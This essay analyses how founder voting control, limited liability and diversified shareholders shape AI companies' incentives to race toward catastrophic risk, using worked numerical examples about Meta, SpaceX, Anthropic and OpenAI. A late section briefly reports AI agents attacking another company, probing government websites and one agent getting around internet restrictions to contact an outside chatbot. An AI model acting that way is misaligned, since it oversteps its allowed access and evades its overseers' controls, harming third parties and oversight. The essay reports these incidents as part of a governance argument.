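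The law makes companies pay damages to people they harm, which is supposed to make them careful. The economist Steven Shavell explained in a 1986 paper, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, why this fails when a company can't afford the damages. Suppose a factory worth $1m has a 10% chance of an accident that would do $10m of harm, and a $300,000 valve would prevent it. The valve prevents $1m of harm on average, so it is worth buying. But the owner can lose only the factory, so the valve saves her just $100,000 on average, and she doesn't buy it.

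Shavell showed that such an owner also has too little reason to insure herself. Full coverage would cost her at least $1m, the insurer's average payout, to avoid an average loss of $100,000. Without insurance, she also avoids a safety check, because an insurer with $10m at stake would probably have insisted on the valve. Anthropic warned investors before its listing that a catastrophic AI incident could be uninsurable, so an AI company might lack this check even if it wanted one.

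The less a company has to lose, the more danger it will accept. Here is the racing example for companies of different sizes, with the same $50bn gain and $10tn catastrophe.

| What the company can lose | Racing pays for it if the chance of catastrophe is below |
|---|---|
| $100bn | 50% |
| $1tn | 5% |
| $10tn | 0.5% |

Only a company that could pay for the whole catastrophe would stop racing at the point where society would want it to. A start-up with a brilliant team and little money may therefore be more dangerous in a race than Meta or SpaceX. A large company can at least partly put itself in the same position by moving its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets, because limited liability usually protects a parent company from its subsidiary's debts.

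Zuckerberg argued against a coordinated slowdown on the grounds that AI companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). This argument is strong when the company can pay for the harm. If Meta's AI leaked banks' files and did $10bn of damage, Meta could pay all of it, so it has every reason to prevent the leak. But the argument is weak for a $10tn catastrophe, because a company worth $1tn would pay at most a tenth of the cost.

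Even a rich company may avoid paying for harm if nobody can prove it was responsible. Meta plans to resume releasing some open-source models, which anyone can copy and change. A court might well decide that Meta is not to blame for what someone else did with a copy.

### The most optimistic founder decides

If founders cared about outsiders as much as about shareholders, they would take the harm to both into account and race only if they thought the world would be better off. But some founders would still misjudge the danger, and one of them might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

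Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper. Suppose several countries could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. They all study the idea in good faith, and most conclude that it would do more harm than good. The country that most underestimates the harm goes ahead anyway, and the result affects everyone.

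The same thing can happen with AI founders. Suppose a project's true value to the world is −1, so it should not go ahead. Each founder estimates that value with a random error whose standard deviation is 1, which means that about two-thirds of estimates fall within 1 of the truth. A founder approves the project if her estimate is above zero, which happens only if she overestimates the value by more than 1. The chance of that is 16%. If any founder can go ahead alone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.84ⁿ, where n is the number of founders.

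| Founders who could go ahead | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

Each of these ten founders is right 84% of the time, and none is reckless. If they decided by majority vote, they would approve the bad project about 0.2% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the founders' errors are independent, that they don't learn from one another, and that one founder's decision is enough to cause the harm. But founders read the same research and hire from the same small group of people, so their errors overlap. If they all made exactly the same error, the chance of harm with ten founders would be 16%, the same as with one. The model also assumes that founders are right on average, but people who found AI companies are probably more optimistic about AI than most people. If their estimates were too high by 0.5 on average, the chance that at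 least one of ten went ahead would rise above 97%.

A milder version of this problem occurs in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Goshen and Hamdani say that the founder would outbid everyone else for her own project. In an ordinary business, this isn't alarming, because the high bidder pays for her own mistake. They also say the law need not know which founders are right, which is reasonable for shoe stores. If ten people open ten stores, customers will choose the good ones and the bad ones will close. But if one of ten AI projects causes a catastrophe, people can't escape the harm by choosing the other nine.

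This gives shareholders' votes a value that the racing example did not show, because they provide a second judgment that founder control removes. Suppose a project needs approval from both the founder and her shareholders, who judge it by the same standard and err independently of her. Each company would then approve the bad project only 2.5% of the time, and the chance that at least one of ten companies approved it would fall from 82% to 23%.

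Shareholders who ask only whether racing will make them richer will catch a founder who has misjudged the market or the risk to the company, but not one who has underestimated the harm to outsiders. The 23% is therefore too optimistic for a danger that falls mostly on other people.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that anyone in this position should be slower to act than her own judgment recommends. She could talk to the others first, ask herself why none of them has gone ahead, or accept a collective decision. In the example, the ten founders could agree to act only if they estimated the project's value at above about 1.1, rather than above zero. The chance that somebody launched the bad project would fall from 82% back to 16%. A good project with a true value of +1 would still go ahead more than 99% of the time, because only one of the ten estimates has to exceed the threshold.

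The world loses almost nothing if founders hold back, but a founder who holds back while the others don't does lose something. Such restraint is also the opposite of what the theory of idiosyncratic vision supports, because the curse gives a founder reason to worry when she is the only one who sees a plan's value.

### Leaving it to regulators

A defender of founder control could accept all this and still say it has nothing to do with share structure. Company law governs the bargain between a founder and her investors, and governments protect everybody else by other means. Pollution limits, for example, apply to a factory whether it has one owner or a million.

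The racing example supports this defense. Banning dual-class shares would give the decision to shareholders who also want to race. Charging the company $180bn for imposing a 2% risk on outsiders would turn its expected gain of $30bn into an expected loss of $150bn, and no owner would go ahead, however the votes were divided. In practice nobody could calculate that charge, but a government could forbid a company to train or release a model until it had taken certain precautions.

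Shavell compared such safety rules with damages in a 1984 paper. Rules work better when companies can't pay for the harm they do, or are likely to escape a lawsuit. Damages work better when companies know more about the danger than regulators do, because a company that expects to pay will use what it knows to prevent harm. Companies couldn't pay for an AI catastrophe, which favors rules, but they know far more than any regulator about what their unreleased models can do, which favors damages.

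Zuckerberg's essay offers part of an answer. Meta proposes that AI companies give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, along with engineers who can help protect critical systems before release, so that the government learns about dangers earlier. But Zuckerberg designed the proposal to avoid delaying releases, and he objects to a "rigid process and review timeline" for every model. He accepts that taking longer might be safer when American companies are more than a few months ahead.

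The regulatory defense is right in principle, but it depends on having rules that can slow a company down. A founder can't easily say that harm to strangers is the government's business while also telling the government not to delay her. Managers at companies without a controlling founder lobby against rules too, and shareholders seldom stop them. Until such rules exist, an investor or lawmaker can't assume that somebody else has dealt with the $180bn.

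### The power to slow down

Voting control lets a founder refuse to race as well as choose to. When the chance of a catastrophe is 2%, ordinary shareholders expect to gain $30bn from racing, and a founder who holds back may lose her job to someone who won't. If she has control, she can keep the model in the laboratory for as long as the money lasts. In this case, her control can't lead to a worse outcome than the shareholders would have produced, and it might lead to a much better one.

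Her control makes things worse if the shareholders see a danger that she doesn't. Suppose the chance is really 10%. Shareholders who know this want to stop, because they expect the company to lose $50bn if it carries on. If the founder thinks the chance is 0.1%, she will carry on, and outsiders will bear a risk that costs them $900bn on average. So the case for protecting her depends on whether founders or shareholders are more likely to recognize serious danger, and on how much each cares about other people.

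Meta provides some evidence that a founder who favors speed will sometimes wait. Zuckerberg said the company had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without calling for everyone else to delay first. Mathur quotes him as saying the delay was "clearly the right thing for people and for us". If it was right for Meta too, shareholders might have agreed to it, so the example doesn't show that his control was necessary.

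A founder with control can start or speed up a race alone, but needs the other founders to end it. Suppose ten founders each independently have a 90% chance of holding back a dangerous model. The chance that all ten hold back is only 35%. Giving every founder the power to decide alone therefore helps racing more than restraint unless they coordinate, and Zuckerberg has distanced Meta from a coordinated slowdown.

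Zuckerberg has accepted a limit on his power inside Meta. He wrote that it would not be in the world's interest, or his own, for him to be the only person deciding how to deploy superintelligence. Meta is introducing a structure that will give independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. The unilateralist's curse is a good reason to want this second judgment.

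But Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace the directors. A board that refused a release once might well prevail, since removing it would be embarrassing, but a board that kept refusing might be replaced. Goshen and Hamdani recommend letting the founder choose most of the board. For a car or a phone, this protects a plan whose losses fall on people who agreed to it. But when a company is deciding whether to release a dangerous AI model, skeptical directors may be the only people involved in the decision who have both a duty to think about safety and the power to refuse.

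### Can racing make the world safer?

In the racing example, there would be no danger if the company stayed out of the race, an assumption many founders would dispute. Musk said he was building AI because he couldn't stop others from doing so. Zuckerberg wrote that falling behind in AI would almost certainly be a larger and longer-lasting national security problem than any particular problem that arises in developing it.

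The effect on society then depends on how racing changes the total risk. Suppose that if the company holds back, a careless competitor takes the lead and the chance of a catastrophe is 3%. If the company races and wins, the chance is 2%. Racing prevents $100bn of harm on average and earns $50bn, so society gains $150bn. Suppose instead that competitors respond by cutting their own safety work, and racing raises the chance from 2% to 3%. Society then loses $50bn, even though the founder meant well in both cases.

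A founder who races because she believes she is the safest is badly placed to judge whether she is right. She knows her own precautions better than her competitors', and she wants to win. If ten founders race for this reason, at least nine are mistaken, and each gives the others another reason to hurry.

This objection doesn't apply to Zuckerberg's argument, which doesn't depend on Meta being the safest company. He thinks that many AI systems with different goals would keep one another in check, and that the greatest danger would come from leading companies training powerful models and keeping them for themselves. One person with a superhuman AI hacker could break into almost anything, but if everybody had one, Zuckerberg expects that people would use them to find and repair the weaknesses first.

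This is a better argument for sharing AI widely than for building it quickly. The balance would be the same if several companies shared equally capable models a year later. Speed is necessary only if someone else would otherwise get so far ahead that nobody could check them.

The argument also depends on defense keeping up with attack. Engineers can often repair software in days, but doctors can't protect everyone against a new disease that fast. Zuckerberg accepts that there are few precedents for judging biological risk, and says that society should adjust its strategy if harmful cases begin to appear. That is sensible if the first case is small, but in the racing example it costs $10tn.

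Zuckerberg's essay also describes a dilemma over recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without waiting for human researchers. He argues that any company that devotes little computing power to it will fall behind, but a company that got far enough ahead could command more intelligence than everyone else combined. He proposes that companies devote enough to self-improvement to stay competitive and commit "the significant majority" of their computing power to serving people. In September he urged other companies to make the same commitment instead of racing, ABC News reported.

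That commitment limits the share of computing power that goes to self-improvement, but not the amount. A company that cut the share from 40% to 30% while doubling its computing power would use 50% more computing power for self-improvement. The phrase "enough to stay competitive" also lets the fastest competitor set the pace for everyone.

Racing could still lower the total risk in some cases. A founder facing a careless competitor might be right to hurry, and might have good evidence that she can't publish. But her claim is about the safety of strangers, not returns, so an investor's agreement to defer to her business judgment doesn't settle it. She should at least be able to say which competitor she fears and what evidence would persuade her to stop.

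## Would diversified shareholders weigh the harm better?

Taking votes away from a racing founder only helps if whoever gets them would slow down. At Meta, most of those votes would go to large funds. Institutions owned 75% of the company's publicly traded shares in June 2023, and many of them also own part of nearly every other large company. The shareholders in the racing example cared about only one company, but a fund that owns the whole market might vote differently, because it loses money when one of its companies harms the others.

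### Owning the whole market

Suppose an index fund owns 5% of every listed company, including an AI company that is about to release a new model. The release would earn the AI company $10bn, but it would also help criminals break into other companies' computers, which would cost those companies $30bn.

| | Share of the $10bn gain | Share of the $30bn loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder with 10% of the AI company and no other shares | $1bn | $0 | $1bn gain |
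| Investor with 5% of the AI company and no other shares | $0.5bn | $0 | $0.5bn gain |
| Fund with 5% of every company | $0.5bn | $1.5bn | $1bn loss |

The fund would vote against the release even if it cared about nothing except money.

Scholars call investors like this "universal owners". The law professor Madison Condon applied the idea to climate change in a 2020 article, *Externalities and the Common Owner*. According to Dharmapala and Khanna's *Controlling Externalities* (2021), she argues that index funds have become more active on the climate because they think about their whole portfolio. A study by José Azar and colleagues, which Dharmapala and Khanna cite, provides some evidence for this. It found that the three largest fund managers mostly put pressure on big companies with high carbon emissions, and that emissions tended to be lower where the three had increased their stakes.

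Gordon (2022), in *Systematic Stewardship*, reaches a similar conclusion by thinking about risk. Owning hundreds of companies protects a fund when one company's product fails, but gives little protection against a financial crisis, which hurts nearly all of them. Gordon calls the second danger systematic risk, and thinks index funds should try to reduce it rather than improve individual companies. If an activist investor wants a large bank to take bigger gambles, for example, an index fund may do better to side with the bank's cautious managers, because the bank's failure could bring down the rest of the portfolio.

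Gordon's main examples are climate change, financial instability and social instability, but an AI catastrophe would fit his argument too. If a third of the outside losses in the racing example fell on other listed companies, a fund that owned the whole market would oppose racing once the chance of catastrophe passed 1.25%. Shareholders who owned only the AI company would support it up to 5%. The fund's limit is still above the 0.5% at which racing stops being worthwhile for society, but much closer to it than the other shareholders' limit.

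Such a fund also has less to gain from a race. If one AI company takes $8bn of profit from another, a fund with equal stakes in both is no better off. (Dharmapala and Khanna point out that this can hurt customers, because an owner of both companies may want them to compete less.)

### Could a founder diversify too?

A founder could in principle become a universal owner herself. Dharmapala and Khanna observe that dual-class shares let her sell most of her stake, invest the money across the market and still control the company. She would then have the same financial reason as the fund to prevent harm and much more power to do so, which is an unusual argument for dual-class shares.

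Few founders have taken this opportunity. Dharmapala and Khanna studied 24 people who controlled large technology companies and found that they kept an average of 65% of their wealth in the company they controlled. At Amazon and Facebook the figure was over 90%. Founders may keep their shares because they are too optimistic about their companies or want to defer tax on their gains. Other shareholders may also want the founder to keep her money at risk.

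Partial diversification wouldn't change much. Suppose the AI company is worth $1tn, all other listed companies are worth $60tn, and the founder has $100bn, all in her own company. If she sells half her shares and invests the money in the other companies, she still gains $500m from the release on the shares she kept and loses only $25m on her new investments. The release would make her poorer only if she sold more than 95% of her shares.

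Diversifying is also nearly the opposite of what Goshen and Hamdani recommend. They want the founder to keep a large stake in her company, which gives her little financial reason to care about losses at other companies.

### The lawsuit against Zuckerberg

In 2022 James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, sued Mark Zuckerberg and the company's other directors for ignoring the interests of diversified shareholders. Zuckerberg owned 13.6% of the company, worth about $67.6bn, and had most of the votes. McRitchie relied on news reports about leaked company documents. According to one, Meta's own research had found that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. According to another, a change to Facebook's algorithm had increased users' activity but made the site "an angrier place".

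McRitchie argued that directors owe duties to the company and its stockholders, and that sensible stockholders diversify. Since a diversified portfolio rises and falls with the economy, he said, Meta's directors had to do what was best for the economy. He also argued that Zuckerberg and the other directors had a conflict of interest because they owned so much Meta stock. If the court agreed, the business judgment rule would not protect them, and they would have to prove that their decisions were fair. To make the change less drastic, he proposed trying the new rule first on companies with an outsized effect on the economy.

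Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* in April 2024 because directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that particular company. He explained that this principle was so basic that no Delaware court had stated it, but many of the state Supreme Court's decisions depended on it, and he had no power to change it. McRitchie had also sued Zuckerberg as Meta's controller. Laster thought it debatable whether a controller owes the same duties as a director, but he assumed so for this case and dismissed that claim too.

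Laster also saw practical problems with McRitchie's rule. Shareholders could challenge a decision because it made money for Meta at the economy's expense, and a judge would have to work out whether it had. Companies that disliked the rule could move to another state. Laster thought governments should control external harm through regulation, and state company law should do no more than stop directors from knowingly breaking those regulations.

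So a fund can't use this theory to sue a founder who races to build AI for harming its other investments, however great the harm. Laster pointed out that a company can put a duty to diversified investors in its charter. But once a company like Meta is public, its shareholders can't add that duty without the founder's votes.

### What the board may still do

In *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, December 2024), Gordon agrees with the result but thinks Laster went too far in saying that directors must focus on one company. He accepts that a court can't force directors to protect shareholders' other investments, but argues that the business judgment rule leaves them free to do it.

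Directors already consider what diversified investors want, he says. A car company might be less likely to go bankrupt if it also owned a chain of hotels, and someone with all his money in the company might prefer that. But diversified shareholders can buy hotel shares themselves, so they would rather the company stuck to cars. Many boards avoid such purchases for this reason.

Gordon's response begins with the rise of founder-dominated companies and mentions Goshen and Hamdani's theory. He disagrees with Laster's view that Zuckerberg's large stake aligns his interests with those of other shareholders. In Gordon's example, a controller owns 50 of a company's 100 shares, which trade at $10. A bidder who could run the company better offers $11 for every share. The controller refuses because being in charge is worth another $1.50 a share to her, and the other shareholders lose their chance to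 gain $1 a share.

Gordon also uses *Sinclair Oil v. Levien*, a 1971 Delaware case. Sinclair controlled a Venezuelan company and made it pay out nearly all its profits as dividends, leaving it little to pursue opportunities elsewhere. The court allowed this because the other shareholders received the same dividend per share. He argues that if the law lets a company serve its controller's wider interests in this way, its directors should also be able to consider those of diversified shareholders.

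This gives a cautious founder a new defense. In the earlier example, a delay cost the company $1.2bn and spared outsiders $7.2bn of expected harm. If more than a sixth of that benefit went to other listed companies, a fund that owned the same percentage of every listed company, including the founder's, would gain overall. The founder could then argue that the delay made her diversified shareholders richer despite the company's loss. Goshen and Hamdani's theory doesn't support this argument, because it covers only the return on the company's own shares.

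Gordon expects directors to listen to shareholders, who can have "the last word" by voting. At Meta and SpaceX, the founder has most of the votes, so the other shareholders can't stop him if he wants to race.

### Changing who votes

Battocletti and Romano (2022), in *Dual Class Shares in the Age of Common Ownership*, contrast Zuckerberg, who had almost all his wealth in Meta, with BlackRock, which managed $10tn spread over thousands of companies. In the full article, Battocletti, Enriques and Romano (2023) argue that the usual debate over founders' visions and private benefits relies on an outdated picture of shareholders. They would limit dual-class shares, and so founders' votes, at companies that can harm the whole economy, with limits that depend on how much harm each company could do. The leading AI companies would be obvious candidates for these limits.

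In *The Social Costs (and Benefits) of Dual-Class Stock*, Shill (2023) also thinks that dual-class shares can harm the public, but doubts that giving shareholders more influence would be enough. He distinguishes two kinds of conduct. In a "frolic", the founder uses the company for something unrelated to her business vision, such as seeking an exemption from a rule that employers' health insurance must cover contraception. In an "exploit", she uses the company's power to do something that may benefit shareholders but harms the public, such as political spending to block antitrust regulation.

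Shareholders have a reason to stop a frolic, but they may be happy with an exploit. If an AI founder spent company money to defeat a safety rule, that would probably be an exploit, because the rule might have reduced profits.

To discourage frolics, Shill would make it easier for shareholders to put proposals to a vote at dual-class companies. Funds could then raise an issue publicly, but a controlling founder could still outvote them. In 2022, Meta's board opposed four proposals about the company's harmful effects, and Zuckerberg had enough votes to defeat them all.

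To discourage exploits, Shill would bar a dual-class company from government contracts for two years after it made a political contribution. This would matter a great deal to SpaceX, which launches rockets for the American government. A founder couldn't outvote the rule, though her company could challenge it in court as a restriction on political speech. But the rule would only make lobbying more expensive, and wouldn't stop her from releasing a dangerous model.

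### What a fund would miss

A universal owner doesn't own everything that an AI company could damage. Suppose a release earns the company $10bn, costs other listed companies $5bn and costs everyone else $100bn. A fund that owned the whole market would still support the release. Gordon raises a similar objection to relying on universal owners, noting that people have interests apart from their investments and that share ownership is very unequal. An AI-designed disease that killed many poor people might do little damage to the stock market.

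The fund may also own many companies that profit from AI. According to Dharmapala and Khanna, six technology companies made up about a quarter of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, by the middle of 2021. Suppose the release in the first example also brought $25bn of profit to chipmakers and data centers. The fund's companies would then gain $35bn and lose $30bn, so the fund would vote for the release, even though the harm to everyone else would be the same.

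Even when the fund would benefit from restraint, its manager may have little reason to push for it. If he charges 0.05% a year, preventing a $1bn loss to the fund earns him an extra $500,000 a year, and he has to pay for the work himself. Competing funds would benefit without paying anything. He also can't easily threaten to sell, since the fund has to track its index. In a follow-up also called *Systematic Stewardship*, Gordon (2023) accepts that current institutions and politics limit how far fund managers can go.

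Founder control makes the problem worse. According to the abstract of another version of *Controlling Externalities*, index funds press companies about the environment mostly in countries where ownership is dispersed. The study of the three largest managers didn't account for who controlled each company, so its encouraging results may not apply to Meta or SpaceX.

Even if funds managed to restrain a company, someone else could buy it. In an example from Dharmapala and Khanna, a company is worth $110 if it pollutes and $100 if it doesn't, and its pollution costs other listed companies $12. Funds that own the whole market would prefer that it not pollute. But a private-equity fund that ignored the $12 could buy the company, let it pollute for a few years, and sell it back to the public. An owner who wanted to race could do the same with a cautious AI company.

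The fund would also struggle as much as any other outsider to estimate the harm. If it underestimated the harm, it would support the release despite having better incentives than the founder.

In a footnote about Meta, Gordon says it is far from clear that the harms McRitchie described reduced the value of other companies. He suggests that someone with all his money in Meta might worry about those harms more than a diversified investor would, because he may feel more responsible for what the company does. An AI founder might likewise worry more about harms from her own model.

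Funds are therefore most likely to help with a danger such as hacking, which is relatively easy to observe and costs other companies money. They are much less likely to help when the danger is disputed or mostly threatens people who own no shares. Dharmapala and Khanna, who are skeptical that either founders or funds will do enough, conclude that government regulation is important.

### Restraint without a controlling founder

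OpenAI has no founder with voting control, but it stopped work several times in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until August 28.

On September 20, an agent in another training run got around internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models that involved tools, Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press connected the pause with earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. A few days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. In internal tests, the model hadn't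 reliably stayed within the limits set for it.

These decisions show that a leading AI company can hold back without giving a founder control. Some of Anthropic's own restraint is also evidence of this, since the company delayed its Mythos model before its founders received their special voting share.

But OpenAI's pauses don't show that ordinary shareholders would have chosen restraint, because the OpenAI Foundation chooses the board, and the directors must ignore shareholders' interests on safety matters. OpenAI may have paused because of this arrangement, or because what had happened frightened its managers.

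OpenAI also had business reasons to stop. Its agents had already attacked another company, and Axios reported in September that a senator had opened an investigation. Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that OpenAI was also trying to raise at least $30bn. Even a board that cared only about profit might have paused. Anthropic's November delay is a better example of acting early, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. By then its founders did have their votes, though nobody knows whether they needed them to delay.

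A better test would be a leading AI company whose ordinary shareholders elected the board and had to decide whether to delay a profitable model before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic, Meta, SpaceX and OpenAI don't qualify, because a founder or a separate body can fill most of the board at each.

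## How much does the founder stand to lose, or to take?

Shareholders who can't remove a founder depend on her wanting much the same things as they do. That is more likely if she owns a large part of the company. Goshen and Hamdani point out that a controller with 80% of the shares can take only from the people who own the other 20%, while one with 20% can take from the owners of the other 80%.

Goshen and Hamdani also argue that investors usually grant a founder control only for as long as she has enough of her own money at risk. They think this shows how far investors trust founders, because investors who simply believed in a founder's plan would let her keep control however little she owned. Investors in SpaceX, Meta and Anthropic have relaxed the requirement to keep money at risk, though by very different amounts.

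### What a smaller stake does to a decision

Suppose an AI company has to choose between two sites for a data center. The first would be worth $1,000m to shareholders. The second would be worth $900m to them, plus $20m to the founder alone, because she owns the land. The second site is therefore worth $920m in total, $80m less than the first.

A founder who owns 10% of the company would lose $10m on her shares by picking the worse site but gain $20m from the land, so she picks it. If she owned 42%, she would lose $42m for the same $20m gain, so she would pick the better site.

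Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000), in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*, turned this into a general condition. Call the founder's share of the cash flow *a*, her extra private benefit *B*, and the total loss from the worse plan *L*. In the example, *B* is $20m and *L* is $80m. Shareholders' cash flow falls by *L* + *B*, or $100m. The founder bears only her share of that fall but keeps all of *B*, so she prefers the worse plan if

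a × (L + B) < B.

Rearranging gives

L < ((1 − a) ÷ a) × B.

For a benefit of $20m, a founder with a 10% stake would accept a total loss of up to $180m, because the multiple on the right is 9. With a 42% stake, the multiple is about 1.4, and she would accept a loss of up to about $28m.

The multiple grows faster as the stake shrinks. Cutting a founder's stake from 50% to 40% raises the multiple from 1 to 1.5, but cutting it from 10% to 5% raises the multiple from 9 to 19. This is why Bebchuk and his colleagues think controllers with small stakes could do far more damage than controllers who own half the company.

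They apply the same reasoning to founders who refuse to sell a business. Suppose a founder gets a personal benefit from running an AI laboratory equal to 5% of the laboratory's value. If she owns half the company, she will refuse offers up to 5% above what the laboratory is worth. If she owns a tenth, she will refuse offers up to 45% above it, and the other shareholders will miss out on the profit.

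The condition measures only how tempted a founder is. Bebchuk and his colleagues note that the law or concern for her reputation may still restrain her.

### Stakes at SpaceX, Meta and Anthropic

The table applies the condition to the running cases.

| Founder | Votes | Share of cash flow | Total loss worth accepting for $1 of private benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk at SpaceX | 82% | 42% | $1.40 |
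| Anthropic's seven founders together | 61% | 22% at most | $3.50 or more |
| Zuckerberg at Meta | 61% | 13% | $6.70 |
| One Anthropic founder | 1.6%, plus one of seven votes in Founder LLC | 3.2% at most | $30 or more |

A filing in August 2026 put Musk's stake at 48.4%, but according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Stock Rises Overnight*, this includes 1.3bn shares he hasn't yet earned and 350m he could buy with options. Without either group he has about 41%, close to the 42% that Adams and Ferreira give. He can already vote the shares he hasn't earned.

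The figures for Meta come from PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, an appeal on an investor network's website. It asks Meta to publish how each class of shareholders voted, so that Zuckerberg's votes don't hide other shareholders' views.

Financial Express reports that each Anthropic founder kept about 3.2% of the Class A shares. Those shares carry 49.9% of the votes, and the founders' special share carries the rest. But Class A may not include all of the company's stock. Dario Amodei's 237m shares were worth about $19.7bn at the offer price, less than 2% of the roughly $1.1tn at which that price valued Anthropic. Unless the valuation counts many shares that employees have yet to earn, other investors must hold stock that earns a share of the profits but has no ordinary vote. On that valuation, the seven founders together own about 13%, close to Zuckerberg's stake,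 and a single founder would accept a company loss of about $55 for each $1 of private benefit.

But no single founder can act on that temptation, because it takes four founders to use the special share. If a deal enriched only one, the other three would lose money by supporting it. The danger is greater with benefits that several founders would enjoy, such as prestige or influence over governments. Four founders with 3.2% each would accept a loss of up to $6.80 for every $1 of benefit they shared equally.

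These ratios can also overstate the danger. A plan that cost Anthropic 1% of its value would cost Amodei about $200m, and few people would pay that much for a little more fame. At a company this large, a private benefit has to be enormous to outweigh the founder's own loss. Musk is the founder most likely to get one that large, because he owns other companies that can do business with SpaceX.

### How far a stake can fall

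Founders sell shares and companies issue new ones, so a stake that reassures investors today may not last. Musk can't sell until June 2027, but the limits after that depend mainly on the voting rules.

At Meta and SpaceX, founders' shares have ten votes each and ordinary shares have one. A founder who held all the ten-vote shares would keep a majority of the votes until those shares fell to one-eleventh of the total, or about 9%. Zuckerberg could sell nearly a third of his stake and still win every vote. Musk may need even less to control SpaceX's board, because SpaceX says the holders of its ten-vote Class B shares elect a majority of the directors by themselves. Whoever holds most of that class can fill those seats. Anthropic's special share carries 50.1% of the votes whatever the founders own, although a founder who sells too many shares loses her say in how to cast those votes.

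Nonvoting shares can remove the 9% limit. *Corporate Control, Dual Class, and the Limits of Judicial Review* (Goshen and Hamdani, 2020) describes how Google's founders used their votes in 2012 to create a class of nonvoting shares. Google could then pay employees and buy companies with new shares without weakening the founders' control. Only about 12.7% of holders of its one-vote shares supported the change. Shareholders sued, and the case settled just before trial. Facebook proposed something similar in 2016, but it withdrew the plan after shareholders sued, and it paid $67.5m in legal fees.

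Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel call people who keep control this way "small-minority controllers". In *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2019), they warn that some arrangements let a controller keep control with less than 5% of the company. At 5%, she would accept a loss of $19 for each $1 of private benefit. They want companies to disclose how far a controller's stake could fall, and consider ways for regulators or large investors to set a minimum. They also suggest extra protection for shareholders once a stake becomes very small.

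A minimum stake fits Goshen and Hamdani's original theory well. In 2016 they wanted courts to protect shareholders from a controller who tried to keep her votes while reducing her stake. By 2020 they had concluded that judges have no way to value control, because its value depends on the particular company and founder. So they wanted judges to ask only who had the power under the charter to make such a change, and to apply the business judgment rule if the charter did not cover the question.

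This is a large concession, because a founder with most of the votes can release herself from the commitment that made her control acceptable if the charter lets a majority amend it. In Goshen and Hamdani's defense, deference can also hurt founders. The board of the broadcaster CBS once tried to cut its controller's votes from about 80% to 17% by giving new voting shares to all shareholders, and a judge who deferred to boards might have allowed it.

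### What a large stake does about catastrophic risk

In the racing example, a company worth $1tn stood to gain $50bn, so its owners profited from racing if the chance of a catastrophe was below 5%. A founder's share of the gain is the same as their share of the loss, so on money alone the limit is 5% whether the founder owns 42% of the company or 3.2%.

It does make a difference if the founder also enjoys racing. Suppose being first is worth $1bn to her in fame and satisfaction.

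| Founder's share of the company | She races if the chance of catastrophe is below |
|---|---|
| 42% | 5.2% |
| 13% | 5.8% |
| 3.2% | 8.1% |

A larger stake makes the founder behave more like the other shareholders, whose limit is 5%, but it can't bring her limit anywhere near 0.5%, the point where racing stops being worthwhile for society.

The same arithmetic applies to a founder with a conscience. In an earlier example, a delay cost shareholders $1.2bn and protected outsiders from much greater harm. Suppose protecting them is worth $100m to the founder. With a 3.2% stake, the delay costs her $38m, so she goes ahead with it, but with a 42% stake it costs her $504m, so she releases the model without delay. A law requiring AI founders to keep large stakes would restrain the vain ones, but it would also make caution more expensive for the others.

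Musk's pay gives him an additional reason to gamble, because it rewards extraordinary success without penalizing extraordinary failure. He earns some of his restricted shares only if SpaceX is worth several trillion dollars, and some of the conditions include a Mars settlement with a million residents. Suppose he could take a gamble equally likely to add $1tn to SpaceX's value or subtract $1.1tn. With 41% of the company, he would expect to lose $20.5bn. If success also earned him shares worth $100bn, he would expect to gain $29.5bn overall.

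A founder's fear for her own family could still hold her back. Suppose she owns 10% of the company and would pay $200bn, if she had it, to save her own life and her family's. If she thinks racing has a 2% chance of killing them, she counts that risk as a $4bn loss. That is more than her $3bn share of the expected profit, so she holds back.

But if she thinks the chance is 0.1%, she counts the danger as a $200m loss against a $4.9bn profit, and she races. The true risk could be 2% in both cases. Her fear for her own life restrains her only if she believes in the danger, and the founder most likely to start a reckless project is the one who doesn't. Fear also does little to restrain her if she expects a competitor to cause the same catastrophe anyway, because holding back would not make her safer. Even if she believed the risk was 2%, she would race if she owned 42% of the company, because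 her share of the profit would be $12.6bn.

### When the vision needs the founder's other company

In the parts-supplier example, the founder owns 60% of a company that she believes needs a component only her own supplier makes. Even if she is right, the component's price determines who gets the value of her vision.

Suppose the component costs the supplier $20m to make, and the product will earn $100m before the company pays for it.

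| Price of the component | Founder's total gain | Other shareholders' gain |
|---|---|---|
| $20m | $48m | $32m |
| $90m | $76m | $4m |

At either price, the founder believes in the product just as sincerely, and the other shareholders are better off than they would be without it. But at the higher price, she collects most of the profit through her supplier, which largely defeats her promise to share the gains pro rata.

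A judge can't easily find the right price, because nobody else sells the component. In 2016, Goshen and Hamdani nevertheless wanted a judge to decide whether a price was fair, rather than giving the other shareholders a veto. They worried that shareholders might block a good deal by mistake or refuse to approve it until the founder paid them extra. They also thought it was worse for a judge to block a fair deal, which may destroy the whole plan, than to approve an unfair price, which moves money from one group to another.

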